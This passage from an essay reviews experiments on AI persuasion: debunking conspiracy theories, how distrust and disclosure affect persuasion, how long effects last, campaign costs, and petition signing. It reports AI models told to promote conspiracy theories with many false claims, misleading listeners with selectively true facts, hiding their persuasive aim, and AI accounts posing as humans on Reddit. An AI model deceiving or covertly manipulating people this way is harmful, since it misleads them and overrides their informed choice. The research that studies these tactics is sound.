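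In the fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it rose by only about 9 points, which could be chance. People may be more careful about a doubtful claim when their name is on it. Nobody published anything, so we can't be sure they would have behaved this way.

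Truth had its clearest advantage when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its success in promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its success against them hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did try, it had only 64% of its previous effect. An AI that gives good advice would therefore seem to lose little persuasive power by being honest, while an opponent with a false case would lose a good deal.

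Whether an AI keeps to the truth depends on the people who build it. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracy theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points among the people it was meant to convince. In those conversations, 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Being right may help an AI more when it is trying to persuade people who feel sure of themselves. In the trivia and logic experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who felt unsure adopted the AI's answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% when it was false, a difference that could easily be chance. True answers were more persuasive only among people who were already very confident, who may have known enough to test what the AI told them. They had no such advantage when the AI merely stated the answer, so the advantage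 seems to have come from the conversation. This is a good sign for an AI that has to correct a confident mistake, although the experiments used questions with provable answers.

### How many facts are enough

The evidence is mixed on whether each extra claim makes an AI more persuasive. When Costello and colleagues told their AI to be brief, it made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, but belief fell at least as far. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to the length and speed of human debaters' replies, it made about 12 claims instead of 37, and its effect shrank by 4.2 points.

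"Short" meant different things in the two cases. The brief AI wrote 588 words over three replies, nearly 200 in each, while the AI in the debaters' contest averaged 55. Two hundred words are enough to answer a person's main reasons for believing something, but 55 may not be. The brief AI also cut its friendly remarks much more than its evidence. Both results make sense if the most relevant facts come first and later ones add less.

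Chance may also explain some of the conflict. At 0.3 points per claim, we would expect the brief AI to do about 2.5 points worse, a difference too small for the experiment to detect reliably. But after adjusting for starting belief, short replies did 2.7 points better, with an uncertainty range from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 better. The result doesn't support the idea that more claims always help, at least against conspiracy theories.

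The subject may also matter. People who believed a conspiracy theory had told the AI which evidence convinced them, so it could begin with the relevant facts. On a political question, an AI may have to try many points before it finds one the person cares about. This would also help explain why a single message did so well in *Just the Facts*, where it answered each person's reasons, while in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the AI people's written reasons in advance made it only slightly more persuasive, so this explanation isn't fully convincing.

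It is also unclear whether more claims persuade people because one of them answers their doubt or because a long list looks impressive. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data do cast doubt on a third explanation, that AI wins by sounding certain, because the AI that beat the debaters used fewer words like "absolutely" and "definitely" than its human rivals. Liu and colleagues, however, had found that such words helped explain one model's advantage over people.

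### What "logical" means here

The AI in these experiments persuaded people mainly with relevant evidence, and rarely with proofs. A man who believes that NASA faked the moon landing may point out that the flag seems to wave, although there is no wind on the moon. The AI tells him that a rod along its top edge held the flag out. This doesn't prove that the landing happened, but it removes one of his reasons for doubting it. After several such answers, he may find the official account more probable than his own.

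Costello and colleagues had an AI sort the claims from their conversations by type. In the first experiment, 47% were specific statements of fact, such as the one about the flag. Only 4% drew an inference, such as that a fake landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. Inferences rose to 16% with GPT-5.2 in the second experiment. But an argument can rely on logic without spelling out each step, and the man can see for himself why the rod matters.

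We also can't tell from the removal of facts how much the reasoning contributed, because the researchers told the AI to avoid evidence, counterargument and reasoning all at once. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of facts, researchers would have to give two groups the same true facts, with a conclusion that followed from them in only one group.

The closest thing to such a test is *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), which examined false explanations that an AI gave for its judgements. People found an explanation less credible when the AI's conclusion wouldn't have followed even if the explanation were true. Similarly, in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), people found arguments more convincing when they noticed no fallacy in them. But they were slightly worse at noticing fallacies when an AI had rewritten the arguments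 in emotional language.

People can also mistake fluent writing for good logic. Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023) reports that messages by GPT-3, an early language model, seemed more factual and logical to readers than messages by people. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), AI systems took the top nine places when judges ranked debaters by how persuasive they seemed, but human debaters were much more competitive when the ranking depended on logical soundness.

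The conspiracy experiments offer some indirect evidence about validity, since no valid argument leads from true premises to a false theory. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, it could still promote a false theory by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. For example, it might truthfully say that a vaccine maker was once fined for hiding test results, and let the listener conclude that the vaccine is dangerous. Only about 6% of its claims were clearly false, yet it raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points. The same model lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against them. The sounder arguments changed belief more, but many people evidently failed to notice that mostly true statements didn't support the conclusion.

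## What distrust of the AI does to its arguments

In most experiments so far, people had no particular reason to think the AI was working against them, but sceptics often believe they have one. A man may accept a chatbot's explanation of why the flag on the moon seemed to wave, but still ask who funds the chatbot when it tells him to have an operation. If such distrust cancelled the effect of evidence, an AI would have to earn people's trust before its arguments could persuade them. Researchers can test this by having the same AI argue with everyone and varying only what people believe about it.

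### A warning that the AI favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. About 93% believed at least one. In the experiment, ChatGPT talked with 2,144 people about a claim each of them believed, and had three replies to persuade them of the economists' view. It was instructed to be persuasive but not to invent evidence.

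Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen, and another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT had been trained on material slanted towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read true facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

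Belief in the false claim, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 among people who had seen the blank screen and by 0.86 among those who had read about Altman. This warning, the strongest, reduced persuasion by 28% (uncertainty range 16% to 40%), and the milder partisan warning reduced it by 23%. Both reduced persuasion more than the general statement that AI can be biased, so people seem to care more whether an AI is on the other side than whether it is perfect.

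The warning had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. Among people who had strongly believed the false claim, 34.4% fully reversed their view after the blank screen, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning, a relative drop of more than a third.

The true reduction in persuasion may also be somewhat larger than 28%. The experiment had no comparison group that had a neutral chat, so some of the 1.20 fall in belief might have happened without any argument. If belief would have fallen by 0.20 anyway, the warning cut the AI's own effect from 1.00 to 0.66, a 34% reduction that still left about two-thirds of the effect.

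DiGiuseppe and Robison used another AI to compare the transcripts in pairs and judge which participant had argued more. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, much as Taber and Lodge's students had done with arguments they disliked. There was little sign that they dismissed the AI or stopped trying. Objections are better for the AI than silence because they give it something to answer. But the warned participants also became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, which would matter if one conversation wasn't enough to persuade them.

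### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

These warnings gave people a specific reason to be suspicious. Other people may discount an argument simply because it comes from a machine. Two experiments tested this by giving people the same chatbot under different labels, and got different results.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. They told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor a more human tone made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts changed people's minds, and that a human expert who could produce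 them as quickly and calmly would have done as well.

The researchers never said outright that the expert was human. In comments afterwards, 45% of people in the "expert" group clearly thought the expert was human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the people who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with people who believed it. Some participants knew the chatbot was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases, but belief fell by 7 points with the AI label and by 13 points with a human one. It barely changed in the control group. The researchers had expected the AI label to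 help, because people might feel less need to save face in front of a machine.

Participants rated the chatbot as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom and dignity when they knew it was an AI. Most of the human label's advantage was associated with the difference in perceived neutrality. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have called the AI biased because it had just told them they were wrong.

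Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differed from the earlier one. People may pay more attention to the source of an argument when it concerns their own health. They may also have become warier of chatbots between the two experiments, after disappointing experiences and critical news coverage. Either would make it harder for an AI that recommends heart operations to persuade people. The word "expert" could be a third reason, since people who believe conspiracy theories often distrust experts too. If so, both of Boissin and colleagues' labels may have put people off about equally.

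The gap in the COVID-19 experiment may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180. Those excluded may have been the most suspicious people in the group, and the researchers didn't remove similar people from the AI-label group. The 87 resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but those traits are weak evidence of how suspicious they were. If the 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, the average fall across the whole human-label group would have been about 9 points, not far above the 7 points in the AI-label group.

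A third experiment supports the view that a plain label does little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had a chatbot argue for government policies with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice that its messages were AI-generated. But 98–99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the notice gave them almost no new information. The experiment shows that labelling an obvious AI has little effect, but it doesn't show whether people would have trusted a human more.

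### Telling people what the AI is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed another group a card with the same notice and the chatbot's actual instructions, which set out which side to argue for and how, and told it to hide its aim of persuading them. This group shifted by only 6.3 points. People argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot. They also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. The shift shrank by about the same amount whether people had initially supported or opposed the policy.

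Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that even a general warning of a few sentences can have a similar effect. Their warning said that chatbots make honest mistakes, but may also emphasise one side of an issue and can be instructed to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, political attitudes changed 48% less when people had read a warning. Telling them which side the AI would take made no clear further difference.

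The combined reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which sounds less dramatic than the percentage. On some topics, the AI hadn't moved people far to begin with. The warning also didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI in general, so they seem to have been more careful only in that conversation.

Costello and colleagues had found much less effect when they told believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds.

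| What people learned before the conversation | Subject | Reduction in the change of view |
|---|---|---|
| The AI had learned from material slanted against their party | Economic misconceptions | 23% |
| The same, with facts about its maker's politics | Economic misconceptions | 28% |
| The AI's side, its method and its orders to hide its aim | British policies | About 50% |
| AI can manipulate people and present one side | American politics | 48% |
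| The AI would try to change their minds | Conspiracy theories | 17%, which could be chance |

Chance may explain part of the difference. Halving the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs would have meant a reduction of about 5 points, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably. So we can't rule out that the disclosure did more harm than the 17% suggests.

People also learned different things about the AI. Someone who describes his conspiracy theory to an AI and gets back evidence against it hardly needs to be told that the AI is trying to change his mind. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to earlier research in which disclosure had little effect when the persuasive purpose was already obvious. Their own card revealed that the AI had been ordered to hide its aim, which is evidence of dishonesty. By the formula for trust given earlier, a listener who learns of such an order should give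 the argument less weight. Orchinik and Rand gave people a similar reason for suspicion by warning them of manipulation and one-sided evidence.

The effect of distrust may also depend on the subject. A voter who learns that an AI was told to argue for a new housing policy can guess that it could have argued equally well against it, so he knows he has heard only one side. But when an AI explains that a rod held out the flag on the moon, there may be no equally good fact on the other side. Orchinik and Rand likewise say that warnings may work differently when an AI is correcting factual beliefs.

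But the topic can't explain everything, since the partisan warnings reduced persuasion on mostly factual economic claims. Nor can awareness of the AI's purpose, since the Canadian and Polish voters in the *Nature* experiments knew that a chatbot would try to persuade them and still moved by about ten points. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to show the same card before conversations about policies and about conspiracy theories, with and without the instruction to hide the aim.

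An honest AI would presumably tell people its purpose, however much that reduced its effect on them. But it would have no secret order to reveal, so the loss might be much less than half.

### People who don't bother to argue

Both the partisan warning and the British card made people argue back more, which may be one reason the AI persuaded them less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on how people argue with a chatbot. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI that took the opposite view. Some participants thought the AI was another person.

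People who knew they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and changed their opinions more. Tomaino thinks this is because arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already believe. People enjoy changing another person's mind, but many participants thought an AI either couldn't hold a real opinion or had a fixed one, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

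The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade their partner. It also shrank when participants received a single message and couldn't reply, as we would expect if the advantage came from how people behave in conversation.

Scott Alexander thought that productive debate requires both sides to accept that they might be wrong, and a sceptic has good reason to want an AI that would listen to him. But if an honest AI tells him that he could change its mind, he may argue more and end up less convinced. The AI would persuade him more easily by letting him think that arguing was useless. This would work as well for bad advice as for good, because it works by making people check less.

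The COVID-19 experiment doesn't fit this account well. Participants argued back about as much under the AI label as under the human one, and were persuaded more under the human label. The topic may explain the difference, since few people care much about when others exercise, but someone who believes that a government lied about a pandemic may argue with anyone who denies it. The advantage Tomaino describes may therefore be weakest with the sceptics an AI most needs to reach.

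The AI's advantage may also come from what people believe about it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found people more open to opposing views on policy when they thought an AI was presenting them. The researchers had expected this because people think that AI knows a lot, isn't biased and doesn't want to persuade anyone. If they are right, a warning about bias or hidden aims removes the belief that made people listen.

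### How widely people distrust AI

Most Americans say they don't trust AI, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, but AI can still influence people in the US. In the study the article describes, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the originals and 84% after reading the summaries. The AI had changed the tone of about a quarter of the reviews it summarised, so people may have responded to a more flattering description without trusting the AI.

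A general statement of distrust also leaves unclear what the person suspects. He might think that AI makes mistakes, that the company behind it wants his money, or that the AI favours the other party. That last suspicion was not yet common in early 2026. Most people who saw the blank screen in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political leanings, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them. The experiment therefore mostly shows how people react when they first hear an accusation, which may differ from how they react once they have believed it for years.

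Evidence is mixed on whether AI can persuade people who already distrust it. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, belief fell even among people with minimal trust in AI. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) gives trust in AI a larger role and concludes that AI persuades only some people. But people who trust AI may be easier to persuade for other reasons, so a link between trust and persuasion doesn't show that trust makes AI more persuasive.

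Disagreeing with people can also make them less interested in consulting an AI again. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, a report from the University of Michigan, describes an experiment in which 482 Americans decided what they would do in a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. When an AI agreed with them, they became more confident. When it disagreed, their confidence did not fall significantly, but they thought the AI understood emotions less well and were less interested in asking it about such things again. The dilemmas had no right answer, so the AI couldn't correct anybody's facts as it could with a conspiracy theory. Much the same is true when someone is deciding whether to spend his last years in clinics.

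### An AI that wants people to obey

None of these experiments tested people who believed the AI had a stake in their obedience. The British one came closest, since people learned that a campaign was using the chatbot and had told it to hide its aim. But that campaign only wanted them to support a policy. An AI that tells millions of people how to act and hopes they will comply might seem to want power over them, even if it gained nothing.

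People often resist advice when they feel it threatens their freedom to choose, a response psychologists call reactance. In the COVID-19 experiment, people felt this threat more strongly from an AI than from a supposed human, although neither asked them to do anything. The feeling would probably have been stronger if the AI had urged them to get vaccinated, and stronger still if they had expected it to give them instructions for the rest of their lives.

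The warnings in these experiments were also mild. Participants read a few sentences from researchers with no obvious side, while a real sceptic might hear the same accusation every week from his friends and the politicians he admires. DiGiuseppe and Robison compare their result with political scientist Jin Woo Kim's experiment on US health-care reform. Information about the reform moved people by 6 percentage points in ordinary conditions, but by only 3 when Kim had first strengthened their party loyalties and then presented the information rudely. DiGiuseppe and Robison think anger over lost jobs and new data centres could create similar hostility towards AI.

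Participants in the British experiment also had to complete at least two exchanges with the AI before they could continue the questionnaire. If half the people who saw the card had been able to refuse the conversation and did, the average shift across the whole group would have been about 3 points instead of 6.3.

Every warned group still moved towards the AI's conclusion on average, which is hard to explain if many people were like Ben, who took an AI's support for a claim as evidence that the claim was false. We don't know whether people who believed that the AI wanted to rule them would also move towards its conclusion. To find out, researchers would need to recruit such people, let an AI give them sound advice on a decision that matters to them, and leave them free to walk away.

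## How far persuasion reaches outside paid experiments, and how long it lasts

Outside experiments, nobody pays sceptics to listen to an AI, and those it persuades may have months to change their minds again before they have to decide anything. Its effect on the public therefore depends on how many people listen and how long they stay persuaded, as well as on how well it argues.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

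In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during people's normal use of a chatbot. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

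The eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on the same question.

The quiet chatbot could have failed because hidden arguments are weak, or because people rarely raised a relevant subject. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and job applications may go two months without mentioning economic policy. If, to take a made-up figure, only one person in ten had raised the subject, and the chatbot had moved each of them by the full 0.36, the average across the group would have been 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. A tiny average effect is therefore compatible with strong persuasion of a few people.

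Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The same limit applies to an AI with good advice. It would argue openly rather than by stealth, and the open conversation was the one that worked, but people would have to agree to have it.

### Getting people to listen

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for good purposes as much as for bad ones.

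To measure how hard it is to get people's attention, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, only 73, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages. Other organisations may get an even lower response, since a university ran the advertisement and people tend to respond more to universities.

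The people who responded on Meta also seemed less willing to engage than the paid participants in the researchers' survey experiments. Sceptics are likely to be among the hardest people to recruit, because someone who clicks on an invitation to chat with an AI probably distrusts AI less than someone who scrolls past.

An AI also needs permission to contact people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms and messaging services already use identity checks, and will probably tighten them as AI becomes more capable. The Zurich researchers got their AI accounts onto Reddit by passing them off as people. An honest AI would have to say what it was, and platforms could refuse to let it in.

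The AI might do better in places where people already have a decision to make. A hospital could invite every heart patient to talk to it before choosing a treatment, and let them decline. That would probably reach a much larger share of patients than an advertisement would, but most political questions have no equivalent setting.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Their survey experiments found chatbots and ordinary campaigning about equally persuasive once people were paying attention. In the first experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained a month later, and the cost estimates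 use that figure.

| Method | Cost of each view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, reached through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, reached through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

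The researchers calculate the last column by dividing the cost by the effect. An advertisement that persuades one viewer in 2,000, at 5 cents a view, costs $100 per persuaded voter.

The chatbot's advantage over the video depends on assuming that, outside a survey, the chatbot would keep all of its effect and the video only 1%. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive when nobody had told people to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest. They assumed the chatbot would keep its full effect even with people who had sent it only one message.

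At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14% of its experimental size, its cost would rise to roughly $340 to $530. To stay below even the $100 estimate, the chatbot would have to keep roughly half to three-quarters of its effect, depending on how the campaign recruited people. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and the estimates don't establish that the chatbot is cheaper.

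The effect of a campaign also depends heavily on how many people engage with it. If 0.9% of the people who see the Meta advertisement have a proper conversation with the chatbot, and 5% of those are persuaded, the campaign persuades about one in 2,300 of the people it reaches, slightly fewer than the one in 2,000 assumed for the YouTube advertisement. On these assumptions, a conversation with the chatbot is a hundred times more likely to persuade someone than seeing the YouTube advertisement, but so few people have one that the overall advantage disappears.

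The word "voter" may also overstate the result, because these people changed their answer to a survey question about tuition fees, and that change may not affect how they vote.

### People who already talk to an AI

A defender of AI persuasion can reply that an AI doesn't need to advertise, because people come to it. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). One user, a West Virginia graphic designer named Adam Johnson, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT before the November 2026 midterms. ChatGPT offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose, but said it shouldn't tell him how to vote.

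Surveys differ on how many American adults have used AI for information about elections. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, cites estimates from 8% to 40%. Many more see AI without seeking it out, and 65% say they at least sometimes come across AI summaries in search engines.

Some regular chatbot users also ask for voting advice as well as facts. *دراسة أميركية*, an article in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, describes a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least once a week. In the weeks before the midterms, 36% of them asked a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. When users had explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

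Getting people's attention is less of a problem when they approach the AI themselves. Someone who asks an AI whom to vote for, or whether to have an operation, has already started the kind of conversation that campaigns pay for. They are also more likely to trust what they read than someone who receives an unexpected message.

But most people who ask an AI for advice are not sceptics. They also set the terms, as Johnson did, so the AI helps them pursue their existing goals and has little occasion to challenge those goals. Commercial chatbots may even lean towards what their users believe. The Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations turned on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary, but a shift towards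 users' existing views would work against changing their minds.

Kalla's experiment is the closest test of this reply so far, because his participants used a chatbot for their own purposes over many weeks. It suggests that daily use alone gives an AI little influence over a particular political view. It doesn't show what would happen if the AI openly offered to discuss the subject and people could accept or refuse.

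### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their contest between AI and human experts. In the three studies of political attitudes, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among the conversations with follow-up ratings, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining effect could easily be chance.

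The AI had therefore kept about 14% of its effect. Experiments with shorter delays found that more remained.

| Subject of the conversation | Delay | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Two months | Nearly all |
| US presidential candidates | One month | About a third |
| British political issues | One month | 36–42% |
| Immigrants' access to college funding | Five weeks | 57% |
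| British policies, in the contest with experts | Ten months (median) | 14% |

The third row comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' large British experiment comparing 19 AI models. The fourth comes from Chen and colleagues and is an average across three questions. The effect of their video of the teacher lasted about as well as the chatbot's. On the tuition question alone, support rose by 13 points, but the gain later shrank to 5, less than 40% of the original increase.

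Conspiracy beliefs are the exception, because persuasion lasts longer on them than on political opinions. A man who learns why the flag on the moon seemed to wave has lost a specific reason for his theory and may never hear a reply, whereas a voter who has moved towards a housing policy will probably hear its opponents again within a week. The difference may also come from differences between the experiments, and nobody has reported following the conspiracy believers for ten months.

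Some of the lost effect may have been politeness rather than persuasion, since a person who has just spent 14 minutes with a persistent arguer may give a higher rating partly to be agreeable. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably argue that politeness can't explain an effect that is still there months later. But this applies only to the 1.9 points that remained, and we can't tell how much of the other 11 was politeness and how much was forgetting.

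They also use the follow-up to test whether the AI wins by overwhelming people. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if the AI's long, rapid replies had just overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than that of the human persuaders. Instead, the AI kept at least as large a share of its initial effect as the humans did. This mildly supports the view that people were responding to the content, though so little of either effect was left that the comparison can't be precise.

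The effects of stories may last longer than those of other kinds of argument. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a study from the University of Waterloo, a chatbot argued about free trade and legal markets in kidneys, using appeals to consequences, duties, emotions or stories. Most of the changes in attitude lasted a week, but only those from stories lasted longer. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in the contest. The study also compared several methods at several dates, so one may have outlasted the others by chance.

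How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on the decision. A patient who signs a consent form the next morning needs to stay convinced for a day, but one who has to take tablets for the rest of his life may need convincing more than once.

### Talking more than once

An AI could bring the subject up again later. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research, because their follow-up measured how much of the persuasive effect remained without any planned reminder.

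Suppose a sceptic talks to an AI once a month, each conversation moves him by 12.9 points, and 40% of his total shift survives until the next one. Eventually, he would be 21.5 points above where he started after each conversation and 8.6 points above it just before the next. If each repeat moved him by only 3 points, because he had already heard the best arguments, he would eventually be 5 points above his starting position after each conversation and 2 points above it just before the next.

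The second version seems more likely, at least if the AI has nothing new to say. A sceptic who keeps getting messages about the same operation may also feel harassed. But Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form something like a relationship with them. Kalla saw no sign of such an increase over eight weeks, though his chatbot could address its subject only when it came up.

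New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments suggesting that a single conversation could also make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events. The participants were 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Within days or weeks of the event, the chatbot challenged their theories, asked questions about their reasoning and admitted when nobody yet knew the answer. If the effect does carry over to future events, an AI may achieve more lasting results by showing people how to test a claim than by winning them over on one policy.

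### Reach and fading together

The effect on a whole public depends on both how many people the AI reaches and how long the persuasion lasts. Suppose 20% of the public has one conversation with the AI and responds like the participants in the contest with experts, while nobody else changes their view. The public's average would rise by 0.2 × 12.9, or about 2.6 points. Ten months later, the rise would be 0.2 × 1.9, or about 0.4 points.

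Only the 20% is invented, but the other assumptions are also uncertain. The true figure could be lower if the people who refuse are mostly sceptics, because the 20% would then include many who already agree and whose views can't shift as much. It could be higher if those who are persuaded then persuade their families.

The example also shows that an AI has more to gain from raising participation than from becoming more persuasive. Doubling either its effect on each person or the number who take part would double the result. But the AI already out-argues champion debaters, and doubling its effect may be impossible, while participation could in principle rise from 20% to 80%. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about digital media, where messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade those who do.

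Small average effects can still decide a close vote. If 20% of voters had a conversation as effective as Kalla's open one, support for the policy would rise by about 4 percentage points, enough to turn 48% into 52% if the vote took place straight away. David Rand told AFP in *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention in the three-country election experiments, as did about one in 25 in the United States. If 20% of voters took part, those rates would change the intentions of about 2% of the electorate in Canada and Poland and 0.8% in the United States. Shifts of this size would help much less in a campaign against a contagious disease, which may need nearly everyone to cooperate.

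### When the other side has an AI too

All these calculations assume that nobody argues back. In a real dispute, the opponents of good advice could use an equally capable AI, and they might be less careful about the truth. When Costello and colleagues let ordinary GPT-4o invent evidence, it promoted conspiracy theories almost as well as it argued against them. If the same people had both conversations and the effects added up, the side that was right would gain only about 1 point.

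Reach could matter more than the quality of the case. If the honest AI spoke to 20% of the public and its rival to 40%, the rival would move average opinion further even if it were slightly less persuasive in each conversation. Rivals can also be people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from friends can be unusually effective, and that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts.

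Competition could also hide persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had superhuman persuasion, we should see its effects, and that there is no evidence of them. This counts against the more dramatic predictions. But if two campaigns each moved a million voters in opposite directions, the election result would be the same as if neither had moved anyone. A shift of one or two points would also be hard to separate from the effects of other events during a campaign.

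Equal access wouldn't make the contest neutral. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both sides rely on the same few systems, power could shift to the companies that build them, since those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. An AI with good advice could then lose simply because the company running it chose not to let it discuss the subject.

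## Whether changed minds become changed conduct

An AI can win an argument without getting anyone to follow its advice. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only people's opinions. The *Nature* experiments, in which chatbots argued for election candidates, didn't measure how anyone voted, an expert told Science Media Centre Spain. But some experiments have recorded what people did after talking with an AI.

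### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI talked with participants for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition, for example to let asylum seekers work or to end the suffering of mother pigs. Anyone who agreed then had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. People who had talked to the AI about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave an average of 8p more to the organisation behind the petition, from bonuses of 50p to £4.

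The second experiment compared eight strategies the AI could use, such as giving people facts about the issue, helping them plan when and how they would sign a petition, or leading them through a series of growing commitments. Facts raised support for the petitions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Planning increased signing by 21.2 points, and an AI that could combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7.

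This is awkward for an AI that relies on sound argument, but facts still had about four-fifths of the effect of the other strategies, and in the first experiment they did about as well. Facts about how pigs live also leave out a premise that someone deciding whether to sign might want, namely that a signature will help the pigs. Facts about what a person's action would achieve did better than facts about the issue, though not as well as planning.

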